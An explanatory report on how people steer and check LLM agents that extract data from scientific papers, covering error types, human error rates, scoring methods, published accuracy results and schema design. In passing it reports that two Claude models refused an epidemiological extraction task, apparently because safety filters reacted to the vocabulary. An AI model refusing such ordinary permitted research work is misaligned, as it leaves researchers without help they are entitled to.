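# Human Steering and Oversight of AI Agents That Extract Data from Scientific Papers

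## What data extraction involves and where people take part

Scientific data extraction means reading research papers and copying facts from them into a table, so that someone can compare or combine results across studies. Medical researchers do it for systematic reviews, which gather the studies on one question under a fixed protocol, and for meta-analyses, which pool the results of such studies statistically. Materials scientists do it to build datasets for machine learning. The work is slow. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), human reviewers took from February to December 2024 to fill in a standard form for 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations.

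Researchers now do much of this reading with extraction pipelines, sequences of software steps that turn papers into a structured table. Some of the steps use large language models, programs that produce text in reply to written instructions. People still write the instructions, and they may inspect, correct or reject the output. How much of this work they need to do depends on where pipelines make errors and on how well people extract data on their own, which is probably less well than most readers of systematic reviews assume.

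### One paper and its six rows

Imagine a paper about two anion exchange membranes, thin polymer films that conduct hydroxide ions. The authors stored both membranes in hot alkaline solution and measured how far their conductivity fell. The experimental section gives the composition in running text: membrane M1 has no crosslinker and M2 has 5%. A table gives the conductivity of each membrane before storage. A figure plots conductivity after 250 and 500 hours, with a legend that labels the membranes "control" and "XL". A dataset on membrane ageing needs six rows from this paper (all the numbers are invented):

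| Membrane | Crosslinker | Ageing time (h) | Conductivity (mS/cm) | Source of the conductivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | none | 0 | 92 | table |
| M1 | none | 250 | 81 | figure |
| M1 | none | 500 | 74 | figure |
| M2 | 5% | 0 | 78 | table |
| M2 | 5% | 250 | 75 | figure |
| M2 | 5% | 500 | 73 | figure |

No single place in the paper holds a complete row. To fill in the second row, an extractor has to read a marker's height against the axis, work out that "control" means M1, and find the composition in a paragraph several pages away. *SALSA* (Schertzer, Gupta and Ramprasad, 2026) describes software applied to this kind of membrane data. Its table also has columns for temperature, humidity and the alkaline solution, because a conductivity means little without the measurement conditions.

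The columns make up the schema, the list of fields to fill. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for systematic reviews, every field has a name, a precise description, a value type and, where relevant, a unit or a set of allowed values. Coding rules accompany the schema and settle doubtful cases in advance, for example which number to record when the text gives a rounded conductivity of 80 and the figure shows 81.

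Software for extracting data from papers is older than language models. The review *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* (2026) begins its history with rule-based chemistry tools such as OSCAR4 and ChemDataExtractor, which used specialised grammars and dictionaries. These tools could be very accurate on narrow tasks but failed when layout or vocabulary varied. From about 2019, researchers trained neural networks on large collections of labelled pages and tables. The networks handled variety better, but each typically performed one step and passed its mistakes on to the next. Language models' share of the methods in materials extraction papers then rose from 3% in 2021 to nearly half in 2025. Steering by non-programmers became practical largely because a user can redirect a language model by rewriting a few sentences, whereas the older tools needed new rules or new training data. *PRISMA-LLM*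 (2026) reports from a survey of 888 papers that automation in systematic reviews is also moving into stages where it can determine which studies reviewers keep and what evidence they take from them.

### What agents do and where a person can step in

In most of these systems, "agent" means a language model with a role, instructions and tools that carries out one part of the work. *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* uses a stricter definition, under which the model must also choose and perform actions, such as querying a database, based on intermediate results. A model that reads a page once and outputs a row would not qualify. The looser definition is more useful here because a person can steer both kinds of model.

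*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes the whole sequence of steps in AgentSLR, a test workflow that copies the practice of a group of epidemiologists. The software first searches three bibliographic databases, then removes duplicates and downloads the open-access texts. People influence this stage through the search query and the inclusion criteria.

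A model then screens the articles, comparing first titles and abstracts with the criteria and later full texts with stricter ones. An average of 9,132 articles per pathogen entered the first screening, and 395 reached extraction. Wrongly excluding a paper permanently removes its values, and people who check the finished table won't see that they are missing. When the researchers replaced the model's decisions on abstracts with the epidemiologists' own, the share of relevant papers that passed both screenings rose from 81% to 92%. Part of that gain comes from the set-up, because labels from the same group of epidemiologists served as the correct answers.

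Parsing turns each PDF into material that a model can process. AgentSLR renders the pages as images and recovers text, tables and equations from them. Figures require more steps. The software by Schertzer and colleagues locates the axes of a plot, reads the tick labels, traces each series and converts pixel positions into numbers. A user can correct the axis limits, rename a series or redraw the region that belongs to it. The user can also send the figure straight to a model that interprets images, but that route produces no intermediate result for the plot, so the user can't correct anything until the numbers come out.

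At the extraction stage, AgentSLR first flags whether a paper contains a given type of data, then fills in forms with a fixed structure. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), one agent reconciles the names that different studies give to the same patient subgroup and draws up an empty table. Another proposes values for the cells, then rereads the PDF to correct them. People can change the schema, the prompts or the coding rules before this stage, or look at the values after it.

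AgentSLR's prototype screen for the checking stage shows the paper on the left and the completed form on the right. Each value links to a highlighted excerpt, and the reviewer verifies, modifies or rejects the value. This is a checkpoint, a point at which a person inspects intermediate or final output and may approve, edit or reject it. The link is part of the value's provenance, the record of where it came from, which can also include the page, the model and the prompt. The export stage then writes out the finished table. Schertzer and colleagues save the settings, the model responses and the user's corrections with the table, so that someone can later rerun one stage without repeating the rest.

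In a steerable pipeline, a user can inspect, change and rerun the instructions, intermediate results and outputs. A fully automated pipeline runs from papers to finished table with no human decision in between. These are the ends of a range, which several papers have tried to divide into levels. *Data Agents* (2026) adapts the scale used for self-driving cars. At level 0 there is no agent, at level 3 agents build and run data pipelines under human supervision, and at level 5 humans are no longer needed. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) defines five levels for research as a whole and finds that most current work is at the second and third, where AI assists a human lead or executes tasks that a human verifies.

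Describing a pipeline by a single level of human involvement can mislead, because people may take part at one stage and not at another. *meta-pipe* (2026) has ten stages and five fixed points where people make decisions: eligibility criteria, disagreements in screening, the type of analysis, the grading of the evidence, and interpretation. None of these decisions concerns the extracted values. The physics pipeline in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) is arranged almost the opposite way. An agent extracts and converts the data by itself, but a person must approve the result before it enters the shared repository.

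### Kinds of error

*Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) checked 201 published systematic reviews of side effects against the original trials and classified the human mistakes. *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* classifies the mistakes of language models, and the two lists overlap a good deal.

- A missed record. In the invented paper the two markers at 500 hours nearly coincide, and a pipeline may return one row where there should be two. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* gives a real case: of 12 subgroup rows that a model had to extract in a single pass, it left out 2, and 8 contained at least one error.
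- An invented value. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, asked the model 22 questions about each of 11 trials and got false answers more often when the paper did not report the item. People have a version of this too. Xu and colleagues found 221 trial entries in which reviewers had assumed zero events for an outcome that the trial never reported.
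- A misread digit. If the authors print M1's initial conductivity as 9.2 × 10⁻² S/cm and the exponent disappears in parsing, the table shows 9.2.
- A right number attached to the wrong group, year or outcome. One meta-analysis in the sample of Xu and colleagues had 482 patients with heart failure in a trial that reported 68. The 482 were patients who had stopped treatment because of toxicity. Another swapped the sizes of two groups, 53 and 55.
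- A wrong application of a definition. Epidemiologists who inspected AgentSLR's output complained that it failed to separate a paper's new findings from earlier results that its authors merely cited. Every digit may be correct in such a row, and the row still does not belong in the table.

The last two kinds are harder to catch because the number does appear in the paper, so a checker who confirms only its presence will accept it.

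### How often people err

Xu and colleagues could not reproduce the data for 1,762 of 10,386 trial entries, or 17.0%. For 526 of these, the reviews gave no definition clear enough to show where the numbers came from, so some may be right. Excluding those 526 lowers the rate to about 12%. The errors affected 171 of the 201 reviews, although 83% of the reviews stated that two people had extracted the data. Most errors had a limited effect on the results. When the researchers recalculated 288 meta-analyses with corrected data, the effect changed direction in 10 and gained or lost statistical significance in 19.

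Experiments show more directly what a second person contributes. In verification, a second person checks a value that someone has already extracted. In independent double extraction, two people extract values without seeing each other's work and then settle their disagreements. Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, in *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, planned to compare the two methods on 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. Li and colleagues later compared them in a randomised trial of the Data Abstraction Assistant, software that links extracted items to their places in a paper. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, give the error rates from both experiments. In their own trial, about a hundred postgraduate students copied event counts and group sizes from 20 medical trials, first alone and then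 in pairs that compared their sheets and agreed on a final version.

| Arrangement | Extractors | Error rate | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | students | 35.2% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Independent double extraction | the same students, in pairs | 22.4% | Zhu and colleagues |
| One extracts, another verifies | reviewers | 17.7% | Buscemi and colleagues |
| Independent double extraction | reviewers | 14.5% | Buscemi and colleagues |
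| One extracts, another verifies | reviewers | 16% | Li and colleagues |
| Independent double extraction | reviewers | 15% | Li and colleagues |

Jensen and colleagues quote 17.7% as the error rate for a single rater, but a second person had already verified those values. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) lists the relative difference between 17.7% and 14.5% as a risk difference of 21.7%, but the absolute difference is about three percentage points. In these experiments, the error rate of independent double extraction was one to three points lower than that of verification, a small gain for the work of a second full extraction.

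The students' results show a larger effect from adding a second person, but they are weak evidence about working reviewers. Experience may matter less than one would expect. Mathes and colleagues found only six studies on human extraction errors. In one, reviewers with minimal, moderate and substantial experience all had error rates of about 25%. In the student trial, those with experience did better, getting 28.9% of cells wrong compared with 39.1% for those without. Pairing did not reduce the share of extracted trials with numbers matched to the wrong group, which was 10.2% before the students compared sheets and 12.7% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the students focused more on whether the numbers were correct than on which group they belonged to.

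This evidence does not establish a single human error rate. The best available figure for careful work by two people is about 15%, but it comes from clinical trials, and how well it applies to conductivities or dark matter limits is unknown.

### Scoring a pipeline against human answers

Researchers score a pipeline against a reference standard, a set of answers that people supply. Jensen and colleagues made theirs in the usual way, with two reviewers extracting the data independently and a third settling disagreements. Given the error rates above, such a standard will contain mistakes, and a pipeline that gets a value right where the reviewers got it wrong will be marked wrong.

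Three scores recur. Precision is the share of returned items that are right, recall is the share of true items that the pipeline found, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a pipeline returns five of the six membrane rows. It misses M2 at 500 hours and gives M1 at 250 hours the composition of M2. Four of the five returned rows are entirely correct, so precision is 4/5 = 0.80, recall is 4/6 = 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. The same output can also be scored field by field, with four fields per row and the source column left out. The pipeline returned 20 of the 24 true fields and got 19 right, so precision rises to 0.95, recall to 0.79 and F1 to 0.86.

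Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and authors do not always make clear which one they mean. AgentSLR also reports a third kind, which only counts records. If the standard has two records and the model returns five, the score is two hits and three false positives, whatever the records contain. *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* recommends reporting both field and record scores, and treats the record score as more meaningful because a correct number assigned to the wrong material is unusable.

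## How accurate pipelines are without human help

In tests without human correction, pipelines got between 42% and 93% of values right. Differences in the models' age and quality probably explain the smaller part of this range. The tests also differed in which fields the pipeline had to fill, how strictly researchers compared its answers with human ones, and how reliable those human answers were. A published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to a new project unless one knows how the researchers measured it.

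### The AgentSLR evaluation

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* reports the most detailed of these tests. It draws on the work of the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group (PERG), whose epidemiologists are reviewing the literature on nine pathogens that the World Health Organization regards as potential causes of epidemics. For screening, the researchers matched 16,248 openly available articles to PERG's decisions about which papers to include. For extraction, the dataset has 3,808 records of parameters such as the reproduction number, 687 of transmission models and 189 of outbreaks, all from reviews of Ebola, Lassa, SARS and Zika.

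The researchers ran AgentSLR with five models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.7 (both December 2025), and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026). They also tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 but got only refusals, which they attribute to safety filters reacting to epidemiological vocabulary.

Scoring the output took some care. One article may contain several records of the same type, and nothing in the output indicates which machine record corresponds to which expert record. The software has to pair them first. For every expert record E and machine record Ê from the same article, it computes a similarity:

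s(E, Ê) = Σ wₖ · dₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of field k, and the weights add up to 1. dₖ is the number of answers the two records share in that field, divided by the number of distinct answers across both. For a field with a single answer, dₖ is 1 or 0. The software then picks the one-to-one pairing of records with the highest total similarity.

Take two rows for membrane M1 from the invented paper, and suppose that a pipeline returns three. With four equally weighted fields (membrane, crosslinker, ageing time, conductivity), the similarities are:

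| Pipeline's row | Reference row: M1, none, 250 h, 81 | Reference row: M1, none, 500 h, 74 |
|---|---|---|
| M1, 5%, 250 h, 81 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| M1, none, 500 h, 74 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| M1, none, 0 h, 74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The best pairing matches the pipeline's first row to the first reference row and its second row to the second, for a total of 1.75. The pipeline's third row has no match, so the count score is two hits and one false positive. The field score is seven right answers out of eight. Spurious and missing rows don't affect the field score.

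The main result is that no model exceeded a mean field-level F1 of 0.67. This score covers only records matched between PERG and the pipeline, in articles that both had included. Papers lost in screening and records the pipeline never returned do not lower it. The table gives the range across the five models. "Flagging" means deciding whether an article contains a type of data.

| Type of data | Flagging F1 | Count F1 | Field-level F1 |
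|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.60–0.72 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Transmission models | 0.87–0.93 | 0.68–0.93 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Outbreaks | 0.61–0.68 | 0.69–0.87 | 0.75–0.84 |
| Average | 0.72–0.80 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.61–0.67 |

Models with similar average scores can make very different errors. On parameters, gpt-oss-120b returned too few records, with a count precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.47, while GPT-5.2 returned far too many, with a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.83. Correcting gpt-oss-120b's output means searching the papers for missing records, whereas correcting GPT-5.2's mostly means deleting rows. Deleting rows is probably easier, since the epidemiologists who inspected AgentSLR's output found that false positives were typically easy to identify.

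Six epidemiologists did that inspection, on output from gpt-oss-120b only. For each article, they first decided for themselves whether it contained relevant data, then looked at an extracted record and marked its fields right or wrong. They judged 77% of the parameter fields, 83% of the transmission-model fields and 80% of the outbreak fields correct. They were less satisfied with what the pipeline chose to extract. Flagging precision was 0.66 for parameters, 0.61 for outbreaks and 0.40 for transmission models, so most of the transmission models it flagged were irrelevant. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant usable "with moderate supervision", they rated the pipeline's competence at 4.23 for parameters, 3.90 for outbreaks and 2.80 for transmission models.

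The precision of 0.40 is odd, because the same model flagged transmission models with a precision of 0.90 when checked against PERG's own labels. The comparison with PERG used only articles that PERG had also included, whereas the six experts received a random selection of the articles that had passed the pipeline's screening. This difference probably explains some of the gap and suggests that precision in ordinary use is closer to 0.40.

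Letting people screen the abstracts raised recall from 0.81 to 0.92 and precision from 0.75 to 0.83. The researchers also tried skipping abstracts and having the model read every full text. This reached a recall of 0.89 without any human work, but precision fell to 0.68, the running time rose from about 4 to 10 hours, and the cost of converting PDFs to text rose from $37 to $303. A team with few people can therefore use more computing time to get most of the improvement in recall that human screening gives, but more irrelevant papers will go on to extraction.

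Using a more expensive model did not help much. A run for one pathogen cost about $14 with gpt-oss-120b, which had an average F1 score of 0.70 across all stages, and $1,348 with GPT-5.2, which averaged 0.69.

### The case for near-full automation

The strongest published case for leaving most of the work to software is *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which presents otto-SR, a workflow that screens articles, extracts data and assesses each study's risk of bias. On 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level human researchers. The extraction model is o3-mini-high, a setting of an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, according to the project's website, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*.

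The researchers had blinded adjudicators re-examine the values in the original reviews and used their decisions as the reference standard. This is a clear improvement on treating a published table as the truth, given how many published entries Xu and colleagues could not reproduce. But if adjudicators look only at disagreements, an error that the review and the pipeline share stays in the standard and counts as a correct answer. There is also some doubt about how far people made the comparisons themselves, since the AgentSLR researchers list otto-SR among the systems whose evaluation used a language model as judge.

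The human extractors' error rate of about 20% is higher than the roughly 15% that experienced reviewers reach in pairs, but lower than that of the students who worked alone in the trial by Zhu and colleagues. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that otto-SR is more accurate than an ordinary extractor, but it is weaker evidence that otto-SR is more accurate than a careful team of two. Its 93% accuracy would exceed such a team's as well if the figures were comparable.

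Cao and colleagues also reproduced and updated an issue of 12 Cochrane reviews, which are widely regarded as the most rigorous reviews in medicine. Their workflow found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it. But two people had verified the pipeline's output before anyone calculated those effects, so even the best case for automation kept human checking at the point where the numbers could change a medical conclusion. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the test, because the tool was still unreleased in 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

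In materials science, *ComProScanner* (Roy, Grisan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-agent pipeline designed to scan thousands of papers without human intervention. The team tested it on piezoelectric ceramics, which produce an electric charge under mechanical stress. The pipeline had to extract each material's composition, its d33 coefficient, which measures the strength of this effect, and details of how it was made. Of ten models from 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek-V3-0324 (March 2025) did best on 100 articles, with an accuracy of 0.90 on compositions and their properties, 0.75 on synthesis and 0.82 overall.

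Compositions are hard to extract in this field because papers often give a formula with a variable and then list the variable's values. ComProScanner usually expanded such formulas correctly, but for one paper on Ca₁₋ₓTmₓBi₂Nb₂O₉ it returned labels such as "CaBi2Nb2O9-1Tm" instead of Ca₀.₉₉Tm₀.₀₁Bi₂Nb₂O₉. A reader would understand that label, but software that predicts properties from chemical formulas couldn't parse it. ComProScanner also sometimes extracted materials that a paper merely cited from earlier work, a mistake the epidemiologists also noticed in AgentSLR.

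The test was easier than real use in one respect. Roy and colleagues used the pipeline's own retrieval agent to select the 100 articles for containing the data, so the test didn't measure how many suitable articles the agent missed.

### Missing values in trials and cost studies

Two other evaluations give less reason for confidence. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 (both February 2025) on 58 randomised trials from six published meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The data the models extracted were mostly correct, but they missed a lot. For statistical results, which are the data a meta-analysis pools, precision stayed above 0.8, but recall ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 depending on the model and the prompt. Of roughly 22,000 errors, 87.8% were missing fields and 10.3%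 were wrong values, such as reporting 32 people in a control group of 17.

Some of those omissions occurred because the basic prompt did not specify which measurements to extract. The reference standard contained only the measurements that each meta-analysis had used. When the prompt listed the outcomes of interest, Gemini's recall on statistical results rose from 0.45 to 0.76. Asking the models to review their own answers produced an average gain of under two percentage points.

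*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial tool on health economics and outcomes research. The researchers compared the tool's output with the table from a review of metastatic pancreatic cancer costs that a separate team had already done by hand. Accuracy averaged 72.93% and ranged from 58% to 88% across individual studies. On average, 13% of the items were incorrect, 8% missing and 5% incomplete. Costs, the main subject of the review, had the highest share of incorrect values at 25%.

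The drug company Astellas sponsored this study, though the result is unfavorable to the tool. The article does not name the language model the tool used, so the figure can't be tied to a particular generation of models. The tool also found only 17 of the 61 relevant articles at full-text screening, but it had no function for that task and the researchers had to improvise one.

### Why the figures differ

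The otto-SR, ComProScanner and meta-analysis results all come from models released within about three months of each other in early 2025, yet the scores range from 93% accuracy to a recall of 0.76 at best on statistical results. AgentSLR used newer models and reported lower scores than ComProScanner. Model age therefore can't be the main reason the scores differ.

Accuracy depends a good deal on how difficult the field is to extract. Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, used GPT-4 in early 2024 to extract six items from each of ten COVID-19 modelling papers. Three items were explicit, such as the location a study analysed. The other three required a judgement about how the model in the paper treated human behaviour. GPT-4 got 28 of 30 explicit items right and 15 of 30 interpretive ones. The two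 human coders also disagreed more often on the interpretive items (11) than on the explicit ones (6). The epidemiologists who checked AgentSLR found a similar spread, with 96% of units correct but only 49% of population groups, a field with many options that have precise technical meanings. An average over all fields therefore depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard fields in the schema.

How strictly the extractions are scored can matter just as much. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3-70B (April 2024) at the UK Health Security Agency and scored the same 173 fields in two ways. It found that 42% had no errors and 68% were acceptable, meaning that any flaw was one a human reviewer might reasonably have made and that would not mislead a reader. For the field "outcome", 1 of 24 extractions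 was fully accurate and 12 were acceptable.

AgentSLR shows a wider gap. Under exact matching, the field for a parameter's numerical value had an F1 between 0.14 and 0.23 with gpt-oss-120b, depending on the pathogen. The six experts judged 81% of such values correct, but they reviewed a different sample and saw only fields the pipeline had filled in, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers suspect that exact matching counted equivalent numbers in different formats as errors, which seems right. For example, 92 mS/cm and 0.092 S/cm are the same conductivity, but a character-by-character comparison would count two errors, one in the value and one in the unit.

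A more flexible judge may be too lenient, which makes its scores uncertain. Roy and colleagues compared answers once by the numerical similarity of their wording and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. Gemini gave higher scores, which they attribute to its better understanding, but leniency could also explain the difference. Human labels can help show which explanation is right. Li and colleagues also used a Gemini model as judge, and they had two people independently label 900 fields without seeing its verdicts. The people and the model agreed on 96% of the fields, which makes this study's scores easier to trust.

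Errors in the reference standard can also make a pipeline look less accurate than it is. Suppose a pipeline gets 95% of values right, the human answers are wrong 15% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The pipeline will appear to be right about 0.95 × 0.85 = 81% of the time, and even a perfect pipeline would score only 85%. When GPT-4 kept disagreeing with their coding, Mahmoudi and colleagues rechecked the papers and found four explicit items on which GPT-4 had been right. Had they not corrected those errors, its score of 28 out of 30 could have dropped to 24. In PERG's data, 53 of the 229 transmission-model records for Zika contained entries that the group's own form did not allow. The AgentSLR researchers removed them before scoring, but a wrong number in an allowed format would have stayed.

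Field-level scores ranged only from 0.61 to 0.67 across five quite different models, which the AgentSLR paper interprets as a sign of a fundamental gap in capability. Exact matching and errors in the reference could also have lowered all five models' scores to a similar level. The experts' ratings of 77% to 83% at least partly support this second explanation, but they are not conclusive because they cover only one model.

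Accuracy also depends on where the values appear in a paper. ComProScanner reads text and tables but not figures, and it was tested on articles where text and tables were enough. In the invented membrane paper, four of the six conductivities appear only in a plot, so a pipeline that doesn't read figures could return at most two complete rows, a recall of 0.33, even if it made no mistakes. *"DIVE" into hydrogen storage materials discovery with AI agents* (2026) describes a workflow that reads data from figures, and reports gains of 10–15% over commercial models that extract the data directly.

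The table shows how old the models behind these results are.

| Evaluation | Model behind the best score | Score without human correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoudi and colleagues | GPT-4, as of early 2024 | 72% of items right |
| Simmons and colleagues | Llama 3-70B, April 2024 | 42% accurate, 68% acceptable |
| Cao and colleagues | o3-mini, January 2025 | 93.1% of data points right |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | recall of 0.76 on statistical results |
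| Roy and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3-0324, March 2025 | overall accuracy of 0.82 |
| AgentSLR | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | field-level F1 of 0.67 |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | not named | 72.93% of items right |

As of December 2026, newer models have replaced these. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, Google from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 4, and Z.AI from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.3. Current models would probably omit and misread less, so these scores are a poor guide to the best accuracy available today. It is hard to guess how much higher current scores would be. Better models don't fix an ambiguous field definition or a faulty reference standard, and an update can even worsen performance on a particular task. In the ComProScanner test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview did worse than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash on most measures.

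### Running a baseline test on one's own papers

For these reasons, a small test on a project's own papers is more informative than any published score. The test should use a random sample of the papers the project will process. Picking papers known to contain the data, as Roy and colleagues did, hides failures to find the data. If many values appear only in figures or supplementary files, the sample should include enough of those papers to score them separately.

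Prompts should be tested on papers that were not used to write or improve them. Mahmoudi and colleagues refined their prompts over seven rounds on the same ten papers they used for the test. They acknowledge the risk that the prompts came to fit those papers in particular, so the final score of 72% may overstate how well the prompts work on new papers.

Two people should extract the reference answers independently, before either has seen the pipeline's output. It is worth recording how often they disagree on each field. If two subject experts can't agree on what counts as the control condition, for example, a low machine score for that field may only mean that the definition is unclear.

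The rules for comparing answers also have to be set before the run. For the membrane data, they might allow any equivalent unit, require exact agreement for values from tables, and accept values from plots within 2% of the axis range. Setting the rules afterwards makes it tempting to excuse the pipeline's mistakes. Reporting both a strict and a lenient score, as Simmons and colleagues did, helps because the difference shows how much of the error is a matter of format.

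The test can follow AgentSLR's scoring method, which pairs the records first and then counts missing records, extra records and wrong fields separately. AgentSLR's score is at the field level, but people who use the final table care about the accuracy of the whole run. The test should therefore also include a whole-run score that counts every true value missing from the table as an error, whether the pipeline lost it in screening, parsing or extraction.

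Where the pipeline and the reference disagree, a third person should check the paper, ideally without knowing which answer came from the pipeline. This person should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because that is the only way to find errors they share.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If 18 of 20 values in a field are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%. With 90 of 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. These intervals are too narrow when many values come from the same paper, since one misread legend can make an entire series wrong. Adding papers is therefore more useful than adding values from papers already in the sample.

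One test run isn't enough. Simmons and colleagues repeated each extraction ten times with identical prompts and almost all randomness switched off, and on average only about seven of the ten answers were the same. Some differences were just in wording, but others changed the extracted value. Three or more runs will show which fields are unstable. The test papers, reference answers and exact model version are worth keeping so that the team can repeat the test whenever the provider replaces the model.

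## Defining the fields, prompts and rules before the run

A baseline test often reveals fields on which two subject experts disagree. No model can fill such a field reliably, because nobody has decided what belongs in it. Deciding this before the run is probably the easiest way to steer a pipeline, since a person writes the rule once and the software applies it to every paper. Experiments with different prompts also suggest that telling a model what a field means and where papers report it can raise accuracy a lot, while general advice to think carefully usually helps much less.

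### From the question to a fixed schema

The research question comes first because it determines what one row of the table represents. *ScheMatiQ* (2026) describes software that proposes a schema from a user's question and a set of papers. The software starts with the observation unit, which is what each row describes, and different questions about the same papers can lead to different units. Asking which membranes lose the least conductivity requires a row for every membrane and ageing time, while asking how laboratories run their ageing tests may require only one row per paper.

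A mistake at this step can cause an agent to miss most of the data. *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025) describes a prompt for extracting lattice constants, the dimensions of the repeating unit in a crystal. The first version implicitly allowed only one alloy per paper. It returned seven entries, six of them correct, from seven test papers that contained 22 alloys. A revised prompt returned 23 entries, but two were for alloys that the papers only cited from earlier work, and it still matched some lattice constants to the wrong crystal phase.

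*Ten practices for successful study coding in research syntheses* (Nelson, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for people who extract data by hand, but most of its advice also applies to prompts. Nelson and colleagues suggest sketching the final report's tables first, so that the schema covers everything they need. Each field should contain only one question. Their example of a bad field is whether a study measured how faithfully staff carried out a programme and reported a figure above 80%. A "no" could mean that nobody measured it or that the figure was 70%. The answer options shouldn't overlap, and the manual has to explain when to record "no", "not applicable" or "not reported".

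Language models can help draft the fields and definitions. For *SciLitBench* (2026), a researcher set the goals, Llama 3.3-70B suggested fields and definitions from a sample of 50 papers, and the researcher resolved conflicts and revised the definitions. For *SciSchema.org* (2026), 12 models each drafted a schema from an expert's specification before seeing any papers. Experts commented in writing on which properties to merge, group, add or describe better, and the models revised their drafts one paper at a time.

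A pilot on a few papers shows which doubtful cases the coding rules have to settle. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* requires human extractors to use a piloted form, and a pipeline needs one at least as much. For each wrong value, it helps to check whether the definition or the model caused the error. If two people agree on the right value and the model still gets it wrong, a worked example in the prompt may help, or the team may have to leave that field to a person. After the last revision, the team gives the schema, prompts and rules a version number and stops changing them.

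### A worked example: the number of participants

A hypothetical paper reports a trial of an insomnia treatment. The researchers enrolled 240 people. After a screening visit, they randomised 212 of them, 106 to each group. They analysed the 197 who completed the final questionnaire.

A model prompted for "the number of participants" could correctly return any of three numbers from the paper. If a reviewer then calculates dropout as the share of participants missing from the analysis, the result is 18% with 240 as the starting number, 7% with 212 and zero with 197. The model may also choose differently from one paper to the next, which would mix three quantities in one column.

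Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, give a sample instruction for this very field. It requests the total number of people "recruited at the start" and rules out the number in each group and the number analysed. That eliminates 106 and 197. It does not clearly decide between 240 and 212, because "recruited" could describe either. A tighter definition names the event that counts:

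| Part of the field | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | participants | n_randomised |
| Type | text | whole number |
| Description | number of participants | people whom the researchers assigned at random to any group |
| Coding rules | none | Add up the groups if the paper gives no total. Do not use the number enrolled or analysed. Leave empty if the paper does not report the number randomised. |
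| Answers the paper permits | 240, 212 or 197 | 212 |

A pilot would probably add to these rules. One paper might describe a trial that randomised 20 clinics with 600 patients, and the team would have to decide which number to record. Another might report two trials, so each row should represent a trial, not a paper.

The review may also need more than one of the three counts. *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), lists both the number randomised and the number analysed among the items to collect for each group and outcome. The number analysed can differ between outcomes because some people complete one questionnaire and skip another, so it needs its own field in a table with one row per group and outcome.

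### ReviewPilot

*ReviewPilot*, from October 2026, builds most of these steps into software. The researcher describes the review in a chat beside a panel that shows the current settings and results. A request such as "add a field for sample size" changes only a draft. The researcher has to confirm the change in the panel, so a passing remark in the chat can't change the settings by itself.

A component called the Prompt Agent writes the review-specific instructions:

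| Document | What the agent works from | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Screening guidance | the review's aims, criteria and search concepts, and up to 200 titles with the openings of their abstracts | the focus of the review, definitions, kinds of study to include or exclude, and tie-breaking rules |
| Schema | the aims, the fields the user asked for and the openings of up to three abstracts | each field's name, type and description |
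| Coding rules | the confirmed schema and passages from up to 25 included papers | which value to record in borderline cases |

The agent drafts the guidance and the coding rules, then revises both against a checklist. The researcher can edit all three documents and must confirm each one before the stage that uses it can start. The researcher can first do a trial run on one to five papers, and its results stay separate from the main run.

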